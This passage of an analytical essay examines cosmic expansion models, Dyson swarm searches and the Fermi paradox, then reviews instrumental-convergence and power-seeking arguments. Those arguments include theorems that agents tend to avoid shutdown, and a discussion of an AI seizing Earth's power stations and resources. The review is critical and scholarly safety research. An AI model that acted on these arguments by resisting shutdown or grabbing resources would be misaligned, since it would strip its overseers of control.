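where α now has different units. Growth adds the most when R is half of capacity, and the maximum is gkL³/4. A civilisation can therefore sustain itself if αeL²/τ is smaller than this, which is true at any reach beyond

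L = 4αe/(gkτ).

This equation has a minimum safe reach, whereas Sebastian's original has a maximum. A civilisation would be in the most danger early on, when it might have to live on its home star's resources until it got past the minimum. After that, further expansion would make it safer.

The revised model is no better grounded in measurement than the original. It assumes that matter is evenly spread, unlike in a galactic disc, and that the civilisation can use all of it. Neither version matches how launch energy scales, since at a given speed the total rises only in proportion to the number of stars settled.

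Sebastian defends leaving out the gains from expansion by citing Wright's result that nested shells of computers around a star add nothing at the Landauer bound. Sebastian infers that spreading computation out brings no benefit. But Wright compared arrangements around the same star, so the result doesn't show that an agent would gain nothing by expanding to another star.

### Burnout in a global city

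Wong and Bartlett start from better data. They use a growth equation that Luís Bettencourt and colleagues developed for cities in 2007:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N.

N is the population, R is now the amount of resources needed to maintain one person, and E is the amount needed to add another. Y₀N^β is the total available for both, where Y₀ sets its scale and β determines how quickly it rises with population.

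Population growth depends on the value of β. If β is below 1, the population levels off. If β is exactly 1, it grows exponentially. If β is above 1, each person becomes more productive as the population grows, and growth accelerates until the equation gives an infinite population at a finite date, which Wong and Bartlett call a singularity. A real city cannot grow infinitely large, so before that date it has to either innovate in a way that resets the equation or run short of resources and shrink.

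Each reset postpones the crisis, but for less time than the one before. The time between crises is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), where N is the population. With a β of 1.2, a population ten times as large has 37% less time, and a population 32 times as large has half as much.

Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet may be turning the whole world into one city of this kind. Eventually the interval would become shorter than the time the civilisation needs to innovate, and the civilisation would collapse or regress, which they call "asymptotic burnout". The alternative is a "homeostatic awakening", in which the civilisation recognises the danger and gives up unlimited growth. Their small-scale examples of this include the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and the fall in the number of nuclear warheads worldwide from more than 70,000 to fewer than 14,000.

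They also speculate that β could rise if interactions between artificial agents came to dominate. They say that if β is below 2, the intervals add up to infinite time, so a civilisation could in principle keep meeting its deadlines forever, but if β is above 2, infinitely many deadlines would fall within a finite time.

That dividing line holds if the population rises by the same amount each cycle. If it doubles each cycle, the intervals add up to a finite time for any β above 1. With a β of 1.2, each interval would be 87% the length of the one before, and together they would last less than eight times as long as the first. On that assumption, the case for burnout is stronger than Wong and Bartlett suggest.

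The evidence for the exponent β is much weaker for a planet than for a city. Bettencourt and colleagues measured exponents of about 1.2 for wages, patents and economic output by comparing cities of different sizes. Such comparisons don't show how one city changes as it grows, let alone how a whole civilisation does. Other quantities, such as the length of electrical cables and the area of roads, rise more slowly than population. Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that there is no evidence yet for their hypothesis. They also say that modern cities are highly resilient and that few have completely perished.

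The equation contains no supply limit, so it cannot show what happens when resources run short. Growth might slow gradually instead of ending in collapse. The claim that a shortage leads to burnout rests on the paper's argument that a civilisation would eventually respond too late, because shocks grow larger while the time to deal with them shrinks.

The equation also omits distance. Frequent contact between people is supposed to produce the high exponent, but settlements around different stars would wait years for each reply. They would behave more like separate cities than like one, and a collapse in one need not spread to the others. Burnout would therefore prevent expansion only if it came before a civilisation could launch self-sufficient copies. Wong and Bartlett expect most burnouts to happen while a civilisation is still on its home planet. As a hypothetical illustration, they put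 a collapse today at between 1,000 and 100,000 years after the start of human record-keeping or language.

Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, dispute the claim that civilisations almost always collapse or stop growing. They argue that continued growth, interrupted by periods of reorganisation, is more likely than Wong and Bartlett allow. According to Sebastian, they suggest that diversity, government expertise and accumulated research could lower β for a whole civilisation.

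If β fell even modestly, to 1.05, the population would have to grow about a millionfold, rather than 32-fold, to halve the time between crises. At 1 or below, the predicted singularities would disappear. Nobody has measured whether these processes lower β on a global scale, so the critique shows that burnout isn't inevitable, but not that continued growth is likely.

### What Sebastian takes from the burnout model

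Sebastian accepts this critique and says his argument does not need the exponent measured in cities. He keeps only the general claim that costs rise faster than size and benefits rise more slowly, ending in collapse or regulation.

In the growth equation, by contrast, the resources available to a population rise faster than its size, while the resources needed to maintain it rise only in proportion. A city in this model gets into trouble by growing too fast for its supplies, but larger size never makes its upkeep exceed its production. Without the city data, therefore, only L²/τ supports Sebastian's penalty.

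He also sketches how a similar pattern would look for large AI systems. For benefits, he takes exponents of about 0.28 and 0.08 from studies of how a language model's errors fall as training uses more computation. For the burdens of coordination, cooling and delay, he chooses exponents of 1.5 or more. With those choices, the burdens must overtake the benefits at some size. He acknowledges that a fall in errors is not the same as a benefit, and he calls the comparison ornamental.

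### What would rescue the idea

Sebastian acknowledges much of this. He says the simulation illustrates a penalty he imposed, and tells readers who doubt the penalty to examine the thermodynamics instead. He also lists omissions from the model, including competition and the spread of ideas between lineages. He claims that expansion is expensive, not that it is impossible. However, his section on thermodynamics supplies the form L²/τ but no measured coefficient for a civilisation.

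He offers one set of real observations, which show that world energy use grew by almost 5% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and now grows by about 1.2%, while energy use per person has levelled off near 2,400 watts. He reads this as consistent with a civilisation approaching the point where it must change or burn out. But almost all of that energy is used on Earth, so a penalty on distance cannot explain the slowdown. Slower population growth and more efficient machines are more ordinary explanations.

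Engineers could gather better evidence by measuring the share of energy that networks of data centres, satellites or AI agents use for coordination as the networks become larger and more widely spaced. If there were a penalty like Sebastian's, that share would keep rising with distance, even when designers gave local machines as much independence as possible. The measurements would also have to show that the loss eventually exceeds the growth that new resources allow.

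A derivation could replace measurements if it applied to loosely connected copies as well as to a single closely connected machine. It would have to explain why an agent could not stop expanding at a safe distance, or split into pieces that share what they have built. Publishing the coefficients and rerunning the simulation with capacity that increases with reach would show how much the current result depends on leaving out the gains in capacity.

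To test the burnout hypothesis, Wong and Bartlett call for global data on how growth and productivity have changed as people became more connected. Their extrapolation would be much more credible if β stayed above 1 for the world as a whole and the intervals between major crises kept shrinking.

| Coefficient or form | Where it appears | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty strength α | Sebastian | Imposed; version 13 gives no value |
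| Growth rate g, and capacity K that does not rise with reach | Sebastian | Imposed |
| Shocks ξ(t) and protection γ | Sebastian | Imposed |
| Splitting thresholds of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40 | Sebastian | Imposed |
| L²/τ for a particle in a heat bath | Boyd and colleagues | Derived |
| L²/τ for a civilisation | Sebastian | Imposed |
| Resources proportional to L³, with a total penalty proportional to L² | The revised model | Imposed, for comparison |
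| Energy per bit proportional to distance squared | Direct light beams | Derived, for mirrors of a fixed size |
| β of about 1.2 for cities | Wong and Bartlett, from Bettencourt's data | Measured |
| β above 1 for a connected planet | Wong and Bartlett | Estimated, by a conjectural extrapolation from cities |
| β above 2 when artificial agents dominate | Wong and Bartlett | Imposed, as a speculative case |
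| Cost exponent of 1.5 or more for AI systems | Sebastian | Imposed |

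## What astronomical searches show about expansion

If expansion were easy, astronomers should be able to see civilisations that have already done it. The astrophysicist Michael Hart argued in 1975 that a spacefaring species would settle its whole galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Even at 1% of the speed of light, probes would cross the Milky Way in about 10 million years, and the galaxy is more than 10 billion years old. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, apply Hart's argument to other galaxies. By this reasoning, most galaxies should be either unsettled or fully settled, and many should be fully settled if spacefaring life is common.

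A galaxy full of Dyson swarms would be hard to hide, because however a swarm uses starlight, the energy has to leave again, mostly as heat. At 300 K this heat is brightest at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, roughly twenty times the wavelength at which the Sun is brightest. Astronomers therefore look for stars and galaxies that give off too much infrared light for the visible light they emit. Most of these searches use data from WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the sky in 2010 at four infrared wavelengths, including 12 and 22 micrometres. The main difficulty is dust, which also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared.

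### Searches of other galaxies

Griffith and colleagues examined about 100,000 galaxies. None gave off more than 85% of its starlight as mid-infrared heat, and only 50 gave off more than half. These 50 appear to be natural, though the team did not check them rigorously. The limits are conservative because the calculation counts all the heat from a galaxy's dust as heat from machines.

Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, looked for a more extreme case, a galaxy completely enclosed by a screen only slightly warmer than the cosmic background, and found none among about 3 million galaxies. When a search of N galaxies finds none, the true share is below 3/N with 95% confidence, so probably fewer than one galaxy in a million is enclosed this way. Lacki concluded that galaxy-wide societies are so rare that they essentially don't exist, but the search did not test for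 galaxies with only half their stars enclosed.

The method that Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* can detect swarms that use much smaller shares of a galaxy's starlight. They modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of 129 nearby galaxies, using brightness measurements at 24 wavelengths from ultraviolet to infrared. Because energy is conserved, a swarm would dim the starlight and add a matching amount of heat. To test the method, they added simulated waste heat to the data. In elliptical galaxies, which have little dust, they detected it about half the time when the swarms used 4 to 5% of the starlight. In star-forming spirals, the swarms had to use about 20% to be detected as often.

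None of the 129 real galaxies showed signs of a swarm. Curtis and colleagues conclude that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms using a quarter of their starlight. They also report an earlier 2026 search by Huang and colleagues, which covered about 20,000 galaxies and put the upper limit on swarms at 1.7 to 2.9% of a typical galaxy's starlight. But that search excluded galaxies whose infrared colours suggested intense star formation or an active black hole, which could have removed galaxies with civilisations.

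*Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) estimates from radio surveys that at most one in a million moderately large galaxies contains a civilisation whose radio transmissions use as much power as a galaxy's stars give out.

Large civilisations could still escape all of these searches. For a typical elliptical galaxy without a bright central black hole, Curtis and colleagues put the upper limit at 0.3% of the starlight, which in a galaxy as bright as 30 billion Suns is the output of 90 million Suns. Their limits also apply only to swarms warmer than 100 K, though Wright found that small, hot swarms make the best use of scarce material, which suggests that this is a sensible range to search. An agent might also prefer dim stars, which are the most numerous and last longest but produce little of a galaxy's light.

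### Project Hephaistos

Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, searches for swarms around individual stars in the Milky Way. In *Project Hephaistos I. Upper limits on partial Dyson spheres*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2022) counted how many stars had the colours that a swarm would produce. Among about 270,000 stars within 330 light-years, fewer than one in 50,000 could have a 300 K swarm that captures 90% of the star's light. Out to 16,000 light-years, the limit was weaker, at about one in 1,250.

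Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, then looked for individual candidates:

| Requirement | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within about 1,000 light-years | 5 million |
| Detected at 12 and 22 micrometres | 320,000 |
| Brightness fits a star with a partial swarm | 11,243 |
| Not in a dusty nebula | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, variability or unreliable data | 5,137 |
| Clear signal at both wavelengths | 368 |
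| Passed inspection by eye | 7 |

All seven were red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars. Their infrared light was consistent with swarms at 100 to 275 K that captured 3 to 16% of the starlight. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, studied these seven and three similar stars, labelled H, I and J. They found that the stars were ordinary red dwarfs, but found no clear explanation for the extra infrared light.

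Other observations point to distant galaxies that happen to lie almost directly behind the stars. WISE blurs together objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart at 12 micrometres, and 12 arcseconds at 22 (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope to look at candidates D and E. In each case, a dusty galaxy about 1 arcsecond from the star in the sky produces the extra infrared light. A swarm at the expected temperature would have appeared less than a hundredth of an arcsecond wide. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked the other candidates against older images and radio surveys.

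| Candidates | Evidence of a background galaxy |
|---|---|
| D, E | Webb images and spectra show one behind each star |
| G | Radio observations show one more than 5 arcseconds from the star |
| B, C | Strong: another object lies where the infrared light comes from |
| A | Suggestive: a radio source typical of an active galaxy almost coincides with the star |
| F, H, J | Ambiguous |
| I | Weak |

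The lack of strong evidence against candidate I is little support for a swarm. Ren and colleagues also rated the evidence for a galaxy behind candidate D as weak, but Webb later found one.

Suazo and colleagues had expected only a minority of their candidates to be chance alignments. They estimated that about one star in 80,000 would have a suitable galaxy close enough behind it, and applied this rate to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three alignments. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some stars were in this group only because a background galaxy made them look bright enough. The same rate applied to all 5 million stars gives about 60 alignments, though many of those galaxies would have been noticed at other stages of the search.

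According to Ren and colleagues, the astronomer Andrew Blain concluded in 2024 that dusty background galaxies are common enough to explain all seven original candidates. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) mentions a separate list of 54 candidates compiled by Contardo and Hogg. No search has yet confirmed a Dyson swarm.

### Fast expanders that nobody can see yet

In 2021 Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson published a model in which expansion can require few resources even though we see no sign of other civilisations. They use "grabby" for civilisations that expand quickly and visibly change the regions they occupy.

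Hanson and colleagues argue that humanity seems to have appeared early. If intelligent life requires n very unlikely steps, the chance of completing them all by time t rises roughly as tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some dim stars will shine for trillions of years, which suggests that most intelligent life should appear far in the future. They explain our early date by proposing that grabby civilisations will fill the universe and prevent later ones from arising.

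Astronomers might not see such civilisations because the fastest ones arrive soon after their own light. Consider civilisations that began expanding a time t ago at speed v. Those within a distance vt have already reached us, and light from those within ct has too. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, for every civilisation that should have arrived, there are (c/v)³ − 1 others that we could see but that have not yet reached us. The table applies this formula to a case in which, on average, one civilisation should have arrived by now. It leaves out the expansion of the universe and any competition between civilisations.

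| Expansion speed | Average number visible but not yet here | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 999 | Practically zero |
| 50% | 7 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.37 | 69% |

An empty sky is therefore strong evidence against common, slow expanders, but weak evidence against fast ones.

Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. These figures depend on inputs of very different quality:

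| Input | Basis | Kind of coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Number of unlikely steps, about 6 | Timing of major events in the history of life on Earth | Estimated, from one planet |
| How often grabby civilisations appear | Humanity's date, treated as a random draw from the dates when they appear | Estimated, if humanity is typical |
| Expansion speed | The absence of visible alien regions | Estimated, mainly as a lower limit |
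| Steady expansion that never stops, visible changes, no latecomers | Chosen to define the model | Imposed |

The model assumes that nothing slows expansion, so it cannot show that expansion takes few resources. It also uses the empty sky to set the speed of expansion, so the empty sky is not independent support for the result. But the model shows that an empty sky alone does not imply that anything hinders expansion.

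### There may be nobody to see

Sebastian's claim that expanders die out would explain the silence, and so would the burnout that Wong and Bartlett describe. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* proposes instead that the galaxy holds a modest number of civilisations that never develop the technology for huge engineering projects or don't want to build them. All three explanations depend on other civilisations having existed.

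Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord questioned that assumption in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying several factors, such as the share of planets on which life begins. They often use a single best guess for each factor, which hides how uncertain the product is.

In a simple example from their paper, a star has a civilisation only if nine conditions are met, each with a probability somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, so an empty galaxy looks almost impossible. But if each probability could equally well be anywhere in that range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. The average is still 100, largely because of a few cases with very many civilisations.

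The uncertainty is much greater, especially about how easily life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used ranges based on published estimates and scientific knowledge to put the chance that we are alone at 53 to 99.6% for the Milky Way and 39 to 85% for the observable universe. These figures depend on the ranges they chose, but their main point requires only that some factors could be extremely small.

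### How much silence can tell us

The evidence favours whichever explanation made it more likely. If a search should find λ expanding civilisations on average, the chance that it finds none is e^(−λ). Suppose λ is 5 if civilisations are common and expansion is cheap, and 0.05 if they are rare and expansion is cheap. If expansion is too costly, no search finds any. Give all four combinations the same starting probability:

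| Civilisations | Expansion | Probability before | Chance of silence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Cheap | 25% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Rare | Cheap | 25% | 95% | 32% |
| Common | Costly | 25% | 100% | 34% |
| Rare | Costly | 25% | 100% | 34% |

With these illustrative numbers, silence almost rules out the possibility that civilisations are common and expansion also takes few resources. It barely distinguishes between common civilisations with resource-intensive expansion and rare civilisations whose expansion takes few resources, since silence is only 1.05 times as likely in the first case.

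Finding no signs of other civilisations raises the overall probability that expansion is difficult from 50% to 68%. The increase depends on how common we already thought civilisations were. If we were 90% sure that they are rare, the probability rises only to 54%. Calculations of the energy needed to launch probes, however, are evidence against expansion being difficult.

Even this comparison overstates the evidence for the penalty, because "costly" covers anything that prevents visible expansion. Civilisations might not want to expand, or might expand without capturing much starlight. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) suggests that timing could also explain the lack of swarms, since abandoned ones break up quickly by astronomical standards.

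### What would count against a penalty

One confirmed Dyson swarm would be weak evidence about how much distance hinders expansion, because its builders may never have left their own star. A galaxy with swarms around most of its stars would be much stronger evidence. If a search had a 5% chance of finding such a galaxy when expansion is easy, and a 1 in 10,000 chance when distance severely hinders it, finding one would favour easy expansion by about 500 to 1.

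Astronomers would first have to rule out dust as the source of the heat. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) predicts that a swarm's heat would have a smooth spectrum, without the features that silicate dust produces. Dust also reddens the light from a galaxy's glowing gas, but a swarm would not. Curtis and colleagues recommend searching the outskirts of quiet galaxies, far from any central black hole, and plan to extend their method to about 10 million galaxies.

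Astronomers would need different evidence to support the idea of a penalty on expansion, such as many ancient civilisations that had each stayed around one star. That would rule out rarity as the explanation for the lack of full galaxies, but not a preference for staying at home.

A full galaxy could be consistent with the penalty if its civilisation had not burned out yet. In Sebastian's simulations, grabby civilisations lasted about 200 million years on average, a thousand times as long as a probe needs to cross the Milky Way at half the speed of light. But a penalty that took effect so late would not have stopped the civilisation from taking the whole galaxy's resources.

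## Arguments about what an advanced agent would choose

Physics determines how much energy it takes to reach another star, but whether the star is worth that energy depends on the agent's goals. Searches of the sky cannot show why an agent that could expand might decline to.

An agent that weighs gains against losses keeps acquiring resources until the next unit is worth less to it than what it must give up in exchange. Economists call this comparing marginal value with marginal cost. What the agent already holds affects this choice only if it changes the next unit's value or marginal cost.

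### Three agents facing the same costs

Suppose three agents can send probes to other stars at half the speed of light, and that a probe needs 50 years to build a swarm after it lands. Each launch uses up one unit of the agent's value, and the first star is worth a million units once its swarm is running. The million is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because even if the probe brakes using fission, a swarm around a star like the Sun would collect a million times the launch energy in about four years.

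The agents differ only in their goals. The linear agent wants as many paperclips as possible, so every star is worth a million units to it. The sated agent values each star less than the one before, with the nth star worth 1,000,000/n² units. The impatient agent also values every star at a million units, but it discounts a gain by 25% for each year it has to wait.

| Agent | Value of a further star | Where it stops |
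|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,000,000 | When no reachable stars are left |
| Sated | 1,000,000/n² | After 1,000 stars |
| Impatient | 0.05 for Proxima Centauri, less for anything further | Before the first launch |

The impatient agent would have to wait about 58 years for Proxima's swarm, and a million units arriving then would be worth only a twentieth of a unit to it now. If each launch used 100 units instead of one, the sated agent would stop at 100 stars instead of 1,000. The linear agent would still gain 999,900 units from each star, so it would keep launching.

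### Costs that an agent does not mind

The sated agent stops only because a launch uses up something that the new star cannot replace. If a launch uses only energy, and the star soon returns far more, the agent has a reason to launch, because its satisfaction still rises with energy, however slowly. Diminishing returns stop an agent when expansion also takes time, brings danger, or uses energy that the agent wanted for something else in the meantime.

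In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) notes that even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to defend the planet and calculate better ways of running it.

Bostrom's most extreme case is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check its count again and again. Suppose the chance of a mistake starts at one in ten and each check divides it by ten. If the agent considers doing a check as bad as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, it stops after eight checks. If it sees no downside to checking, it never stops. The downside has to involve something the agent cares about, and an agent that cares only about its 32 paperclips does not mind using joules that have no other use.

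Impatience is also less of a barrier than the table suggests. An agent that discounts the future by 5% a year would not launch a probe directly to a star more than about 110 light-years away, but a colony at that distance could launch one to a star 5 light-years further on. Bostrom points out that an agent discounts the resources it will spend in the future as well as those it will gain. Seen from home, both the launch and the star it gains are centuries away, so discounting shrinks their values by nearly the same factor. The extra hop takes 60 years including construction, which leaves the star worth about 46,000 times the resources spent on the launch. Whether expansion is worthwhile therefore depends on the wait for a single hop rather than the total distance. With these numbers, discounting prevents expansion only if the rate is above roughly 21% a year.

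### Why most goals might call for resources

The linear agent is only one possibility, and the instrumental convergence thesis is an attempt to predict what agents would do when we do not know their goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that even AI systems with harmless goals could behave harmfully unless their designers took great care. A talk on the same argument, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. On this argument, even a robot built only to play chess would try to acquire these resources, and its goal would give it no reason to avoid hurting people.

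In Bostrom's version of the thesis, whether an agent expands depends on its circumstances. Acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to reach them or turn them into something useful, or for one that starts after rivals have taken everything within reach.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into theorems. Their agent acts in a universe divided into regions. It scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and picks the plan with the highest total. A "cheap lunch" is a plan, such as building solar panels, that borrows resources to work in a region, returns all of them, and yields something extra. They prove that if the agent is indifferent to a region, and the extra resources from a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without outside help, then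 every best plan takes resources from that region.

Physical limits matter to this proof because they affect whether a region offers a "cheap lunch", meaning more resources than an agent spends to get them. If reaching a region took more energy than the region supplied, the theorem would not apply there. The transport calculations suggest that most stars would easily supply more energy than it takes to reach them.

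In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the states favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can shut down, or stay on and then choose between two other final states. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Shutting down has the highest reward in two of them, so the best policy is to stay on in the other four. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, staying on would be best in 99% of the arrangements.

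In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the theorems support only the claim that agents preserve options and avoid shutdown, which falls short of showing that they seek power. The theorems also describe the best policy for a given reward, but a trained system may have learned a different one.

### Useful to have, but not always worth getting

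In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give a one-line proof that gaining options can't leave an agent worse off if it keeps every plan it had before, at the same value. The agent can ignore the new options, so the best plan in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller one. But they note that acquiring options in practice takes time, can change the agent's surroundings, and may provoke a response. The old plans are then no longer available on the same terms, and the proof does not apply.

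An argument from options holds when waiting loses little value and fails when it loses a lot. For example, suppose an agent can accept one outcome now, or wait and choose the best of nine others. Each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1. The agent waits 90% of the time if waiting loses no value, 89% if it loses 0.01, and 40% if it loses 0.5. With a loss of 0.5, even an unlimited number of outcomes could not raise the figure above 50%. The low energy requirements of launching probes are therefore important to the argument.

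Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth the time it takes to get. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one because they would rather spend the time on other things. Likewise, an AI that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first, since that would delay the milk.

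Gallow then asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were picked at random. Each complete way the world could turn out, including what the agent does, gets an independent random score. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. But it has general biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards acts that lead to more choices later, and often towards keeping its present desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

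Even the bias towards having more choices later does not make an agent cautious. In one of Gallow's cases, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. A random agent will often play, because playing can lead to more choices.

The result depends on what "random" means. Among Gallow's agents, one that loves a world with 1,000 paperclips is no more likely than any other to love a world with 1,001. People train AI systems to write software, run factories or prove theorems rather than giving them goals like that, and more energy and computing would help with all of these tasks. Gallow accepts that training might make a system's desires predictable, and calls for empirical work on what they will be. The result is therefore a good objection to the claim that rationality alone produces a desire for resources, but a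 weak reason to expect real systems to lack that desire.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the thesis but doubts how much it can predict. Suppose one option would let an agent bring about outcome A or B, and another would let it bring about any of A, B, C and D. The second option is at least as good whatever the agent wants. But if one option allows A or B and the other allows C or D, neither gives more power in general, and we would need to know the agent's goals to predict its choice. Tarsney proves that many decisions are of the second kind.

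A strict ranking by power often can't settle whether an agent would choose expansion that uses a lot of resources, even if almost any goal a designer would choose favours one side. An agent that launches a probe gains what it can do with another star in a few centuries, but loses what it could have done with the energy today. Tarsney adds that the thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since it could then achieve almost anything it might want.

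Thorstad also objects that wanting resources does not imply going to any length to get them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses the example of a bank robbery. Money would serve many of a person's goals, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about others, fairness and the law. Similarly, an AI system could want more resources and still refuse to harm anyone to get them. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that the system would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

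Physics can't settle what an advanced agent would choose. An agent with several goals may stop pursuing one of them long before energy limits force it to, because continuing would mean harming others. Thorstad expects capable systems to understand such reasons, and reports that a language model asked to cure cancer as fast as possible refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of research. A model's answers in a chat are weak evidence of how it would act on its own with much at stake, and a system may understand a moral reason without acting on it.

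### Does thermodynamics favour growth?

Some writers think physics pushes agents to expand. Zhu and Zhu call the growth of complex systems one of the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe" and say any attempt to halt it goes against the nature of life. Supporters of effective accelerationism, an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped start in 2022, want to speed up technology and the growth of civilisation, partly because they believe the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy.

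In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) offers a more careful version as a conjecture. When a large difference in temperature or some other quantity drives a system hard, structures that break down the difference faster tend to prevail. For example, a fluid heated strongly enough from below forms rolling cells that carry heat upwards faster than conduction could. Fagan thinks intelligence arises in a similar way, by opening routes for energy that simpler systems cannot reach. The conjecture covers only strongly driven systems, because dissipation tends to fall to a minimum near equilibrium.

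Even if the conjecture is true, it does not give an agent a reason to do anything. Fagan says that the fluid does not choose to organise itself, whereas an agent does choose. The agent cannot work out whether more energy would serve its goals from the fact that systems of its kind tend to use more. That tendency is also not an argument against limiting energy use.

The conjecture is also a poor basis for predictions about agents, because rapid dissipation does not require intelligence. A black, lifeless rock in the Earth's place would turn about 43% more sunlight into heat than the Earth does. A cloud of dust around the Sun could produce waste heat as fast as a Dyson swarm, so a tendency toward dissipation alone would not make the swarm more likely than the dust. By Fagan's own measure, a system is more intelligent if it does more useful work for each unit of information it irreversibly processes,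 so an agent could become more intelligent by wasting less.

Zhu and Zhu do not treat growth as inevitable in their own forecasts, which sketch four paths for humanity's heat output. On one path, society uses AI to cut waste and keeps much of the saving, so heat output settles below today's level. On the "accelerationist curve", society puts every saving back into computing until the planet nearly reaches its heat limit. Society could not choose between these paths if physical laws made growth inevitable.

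It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that natural selection could favour expansion even if most agents had no wish to expand. When many self-copying systems vary and pass on their traits, the ones that gather more energy often leave more copies. This requires a varied population, so a single agent that kept its copies identical and under control would not face such selection.

### What rivals change

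Robin Hanson explored this kind of selection in his 1998 paper "Burning the Cosmic Commons". If nothing travels faster than light, no central authority can restrain colonists at the edge of a settled region. The colonies that launch new probes soonest and fastest take the next stars, so their habits come to dominate the frontier, whatever most colonists further back would prefer. The leading colonies may use up much of what they find to stay ahead.

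Competition can make it rational for each agent to waste resources. Suppose two agents want the same star, 100 light-years away, and the first to arrive keeps it. A probe travelling at 80% of the speed of light would arrive 75 years sooner than one at 50% but, with fusion braking, would need about 2,900 times as much launch energy. An agent without rivals might well choose the slower probe, but two rivals each have a reason to send a faster probe than the other. In a standard economic model of such contests, where only one side wins and neither recovers what it spent, two equal competitors together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth.

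Rivals can remove the sated agent's stopping point. Alone, it stops after 1,000 stars, when the next is worth less than one unit. Its stars are then worth about 1.6 million units in total. Suppose that leaving the next star to a rival would raise the agent's chance of losing everything by one in 10,000. Taking that star is now worth an extra 164 units. If every further star carries the same threat, the agent never stops, and an outside observer can't distinguish its behavior from the linear agent's.

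Competition does not always push an agent to expand, because a rival may already hold the resources or may attack an agent that grows too fast. Bostrom warns that an agent unsure whether other powerful agents exist faces strategic questions that nobody understands well. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar problem among companies and states developing AI today, where each may cut back on safety testing for fear of falling behind. Such races can happen without space travel.

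### Resources close to home

The main safety concern about resource acquisition is that an AI system might take control of things people depend on, and those things are on Earth. Penalties that rise with distance do little to prevent this. Suppose a penalty rises with the square of reach, like the one in Sebastian's simulation, and is strong enough to cancel all growth at the distance of Proxima Centauri. The same penalty would reduce growth by about one part in 80 million at Neptune's distance from the Sun and one part in 70 billion at Earth's.

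Delay is just as weak a restraint. Light can travel halfway around the Earth in less than a tenth of a second, so an agent could easily run the whole planet as one system. The impatient agent, which would not send even one probe to Proxima, would still be eager to dismantle Mercury. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, each square kilometre of collectors there could produce about 670 more square kilometres in five years. At a discount of 25% a year, those are worth about 159 square kilometres today. The sated agent would also want the Sun's energy, because it values the first star most.

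The Earth's heat limit is closer, but an agent could still use about 500 times as much power as humanity does now before its waste heat warmed the planet by 6 K. It could therefore take over every power station and data centre in the world without coming near that limit.

Some people have argued that an advanced AI would leave the Earth alone because space contains far more resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent can take resources from both places, so it would have reason to exploit the Earth if doing so yielded more resources than it used. Each square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on it store about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy on average. People already live off a surplus from the Earth's surface, so a more capable agent presumably could too.

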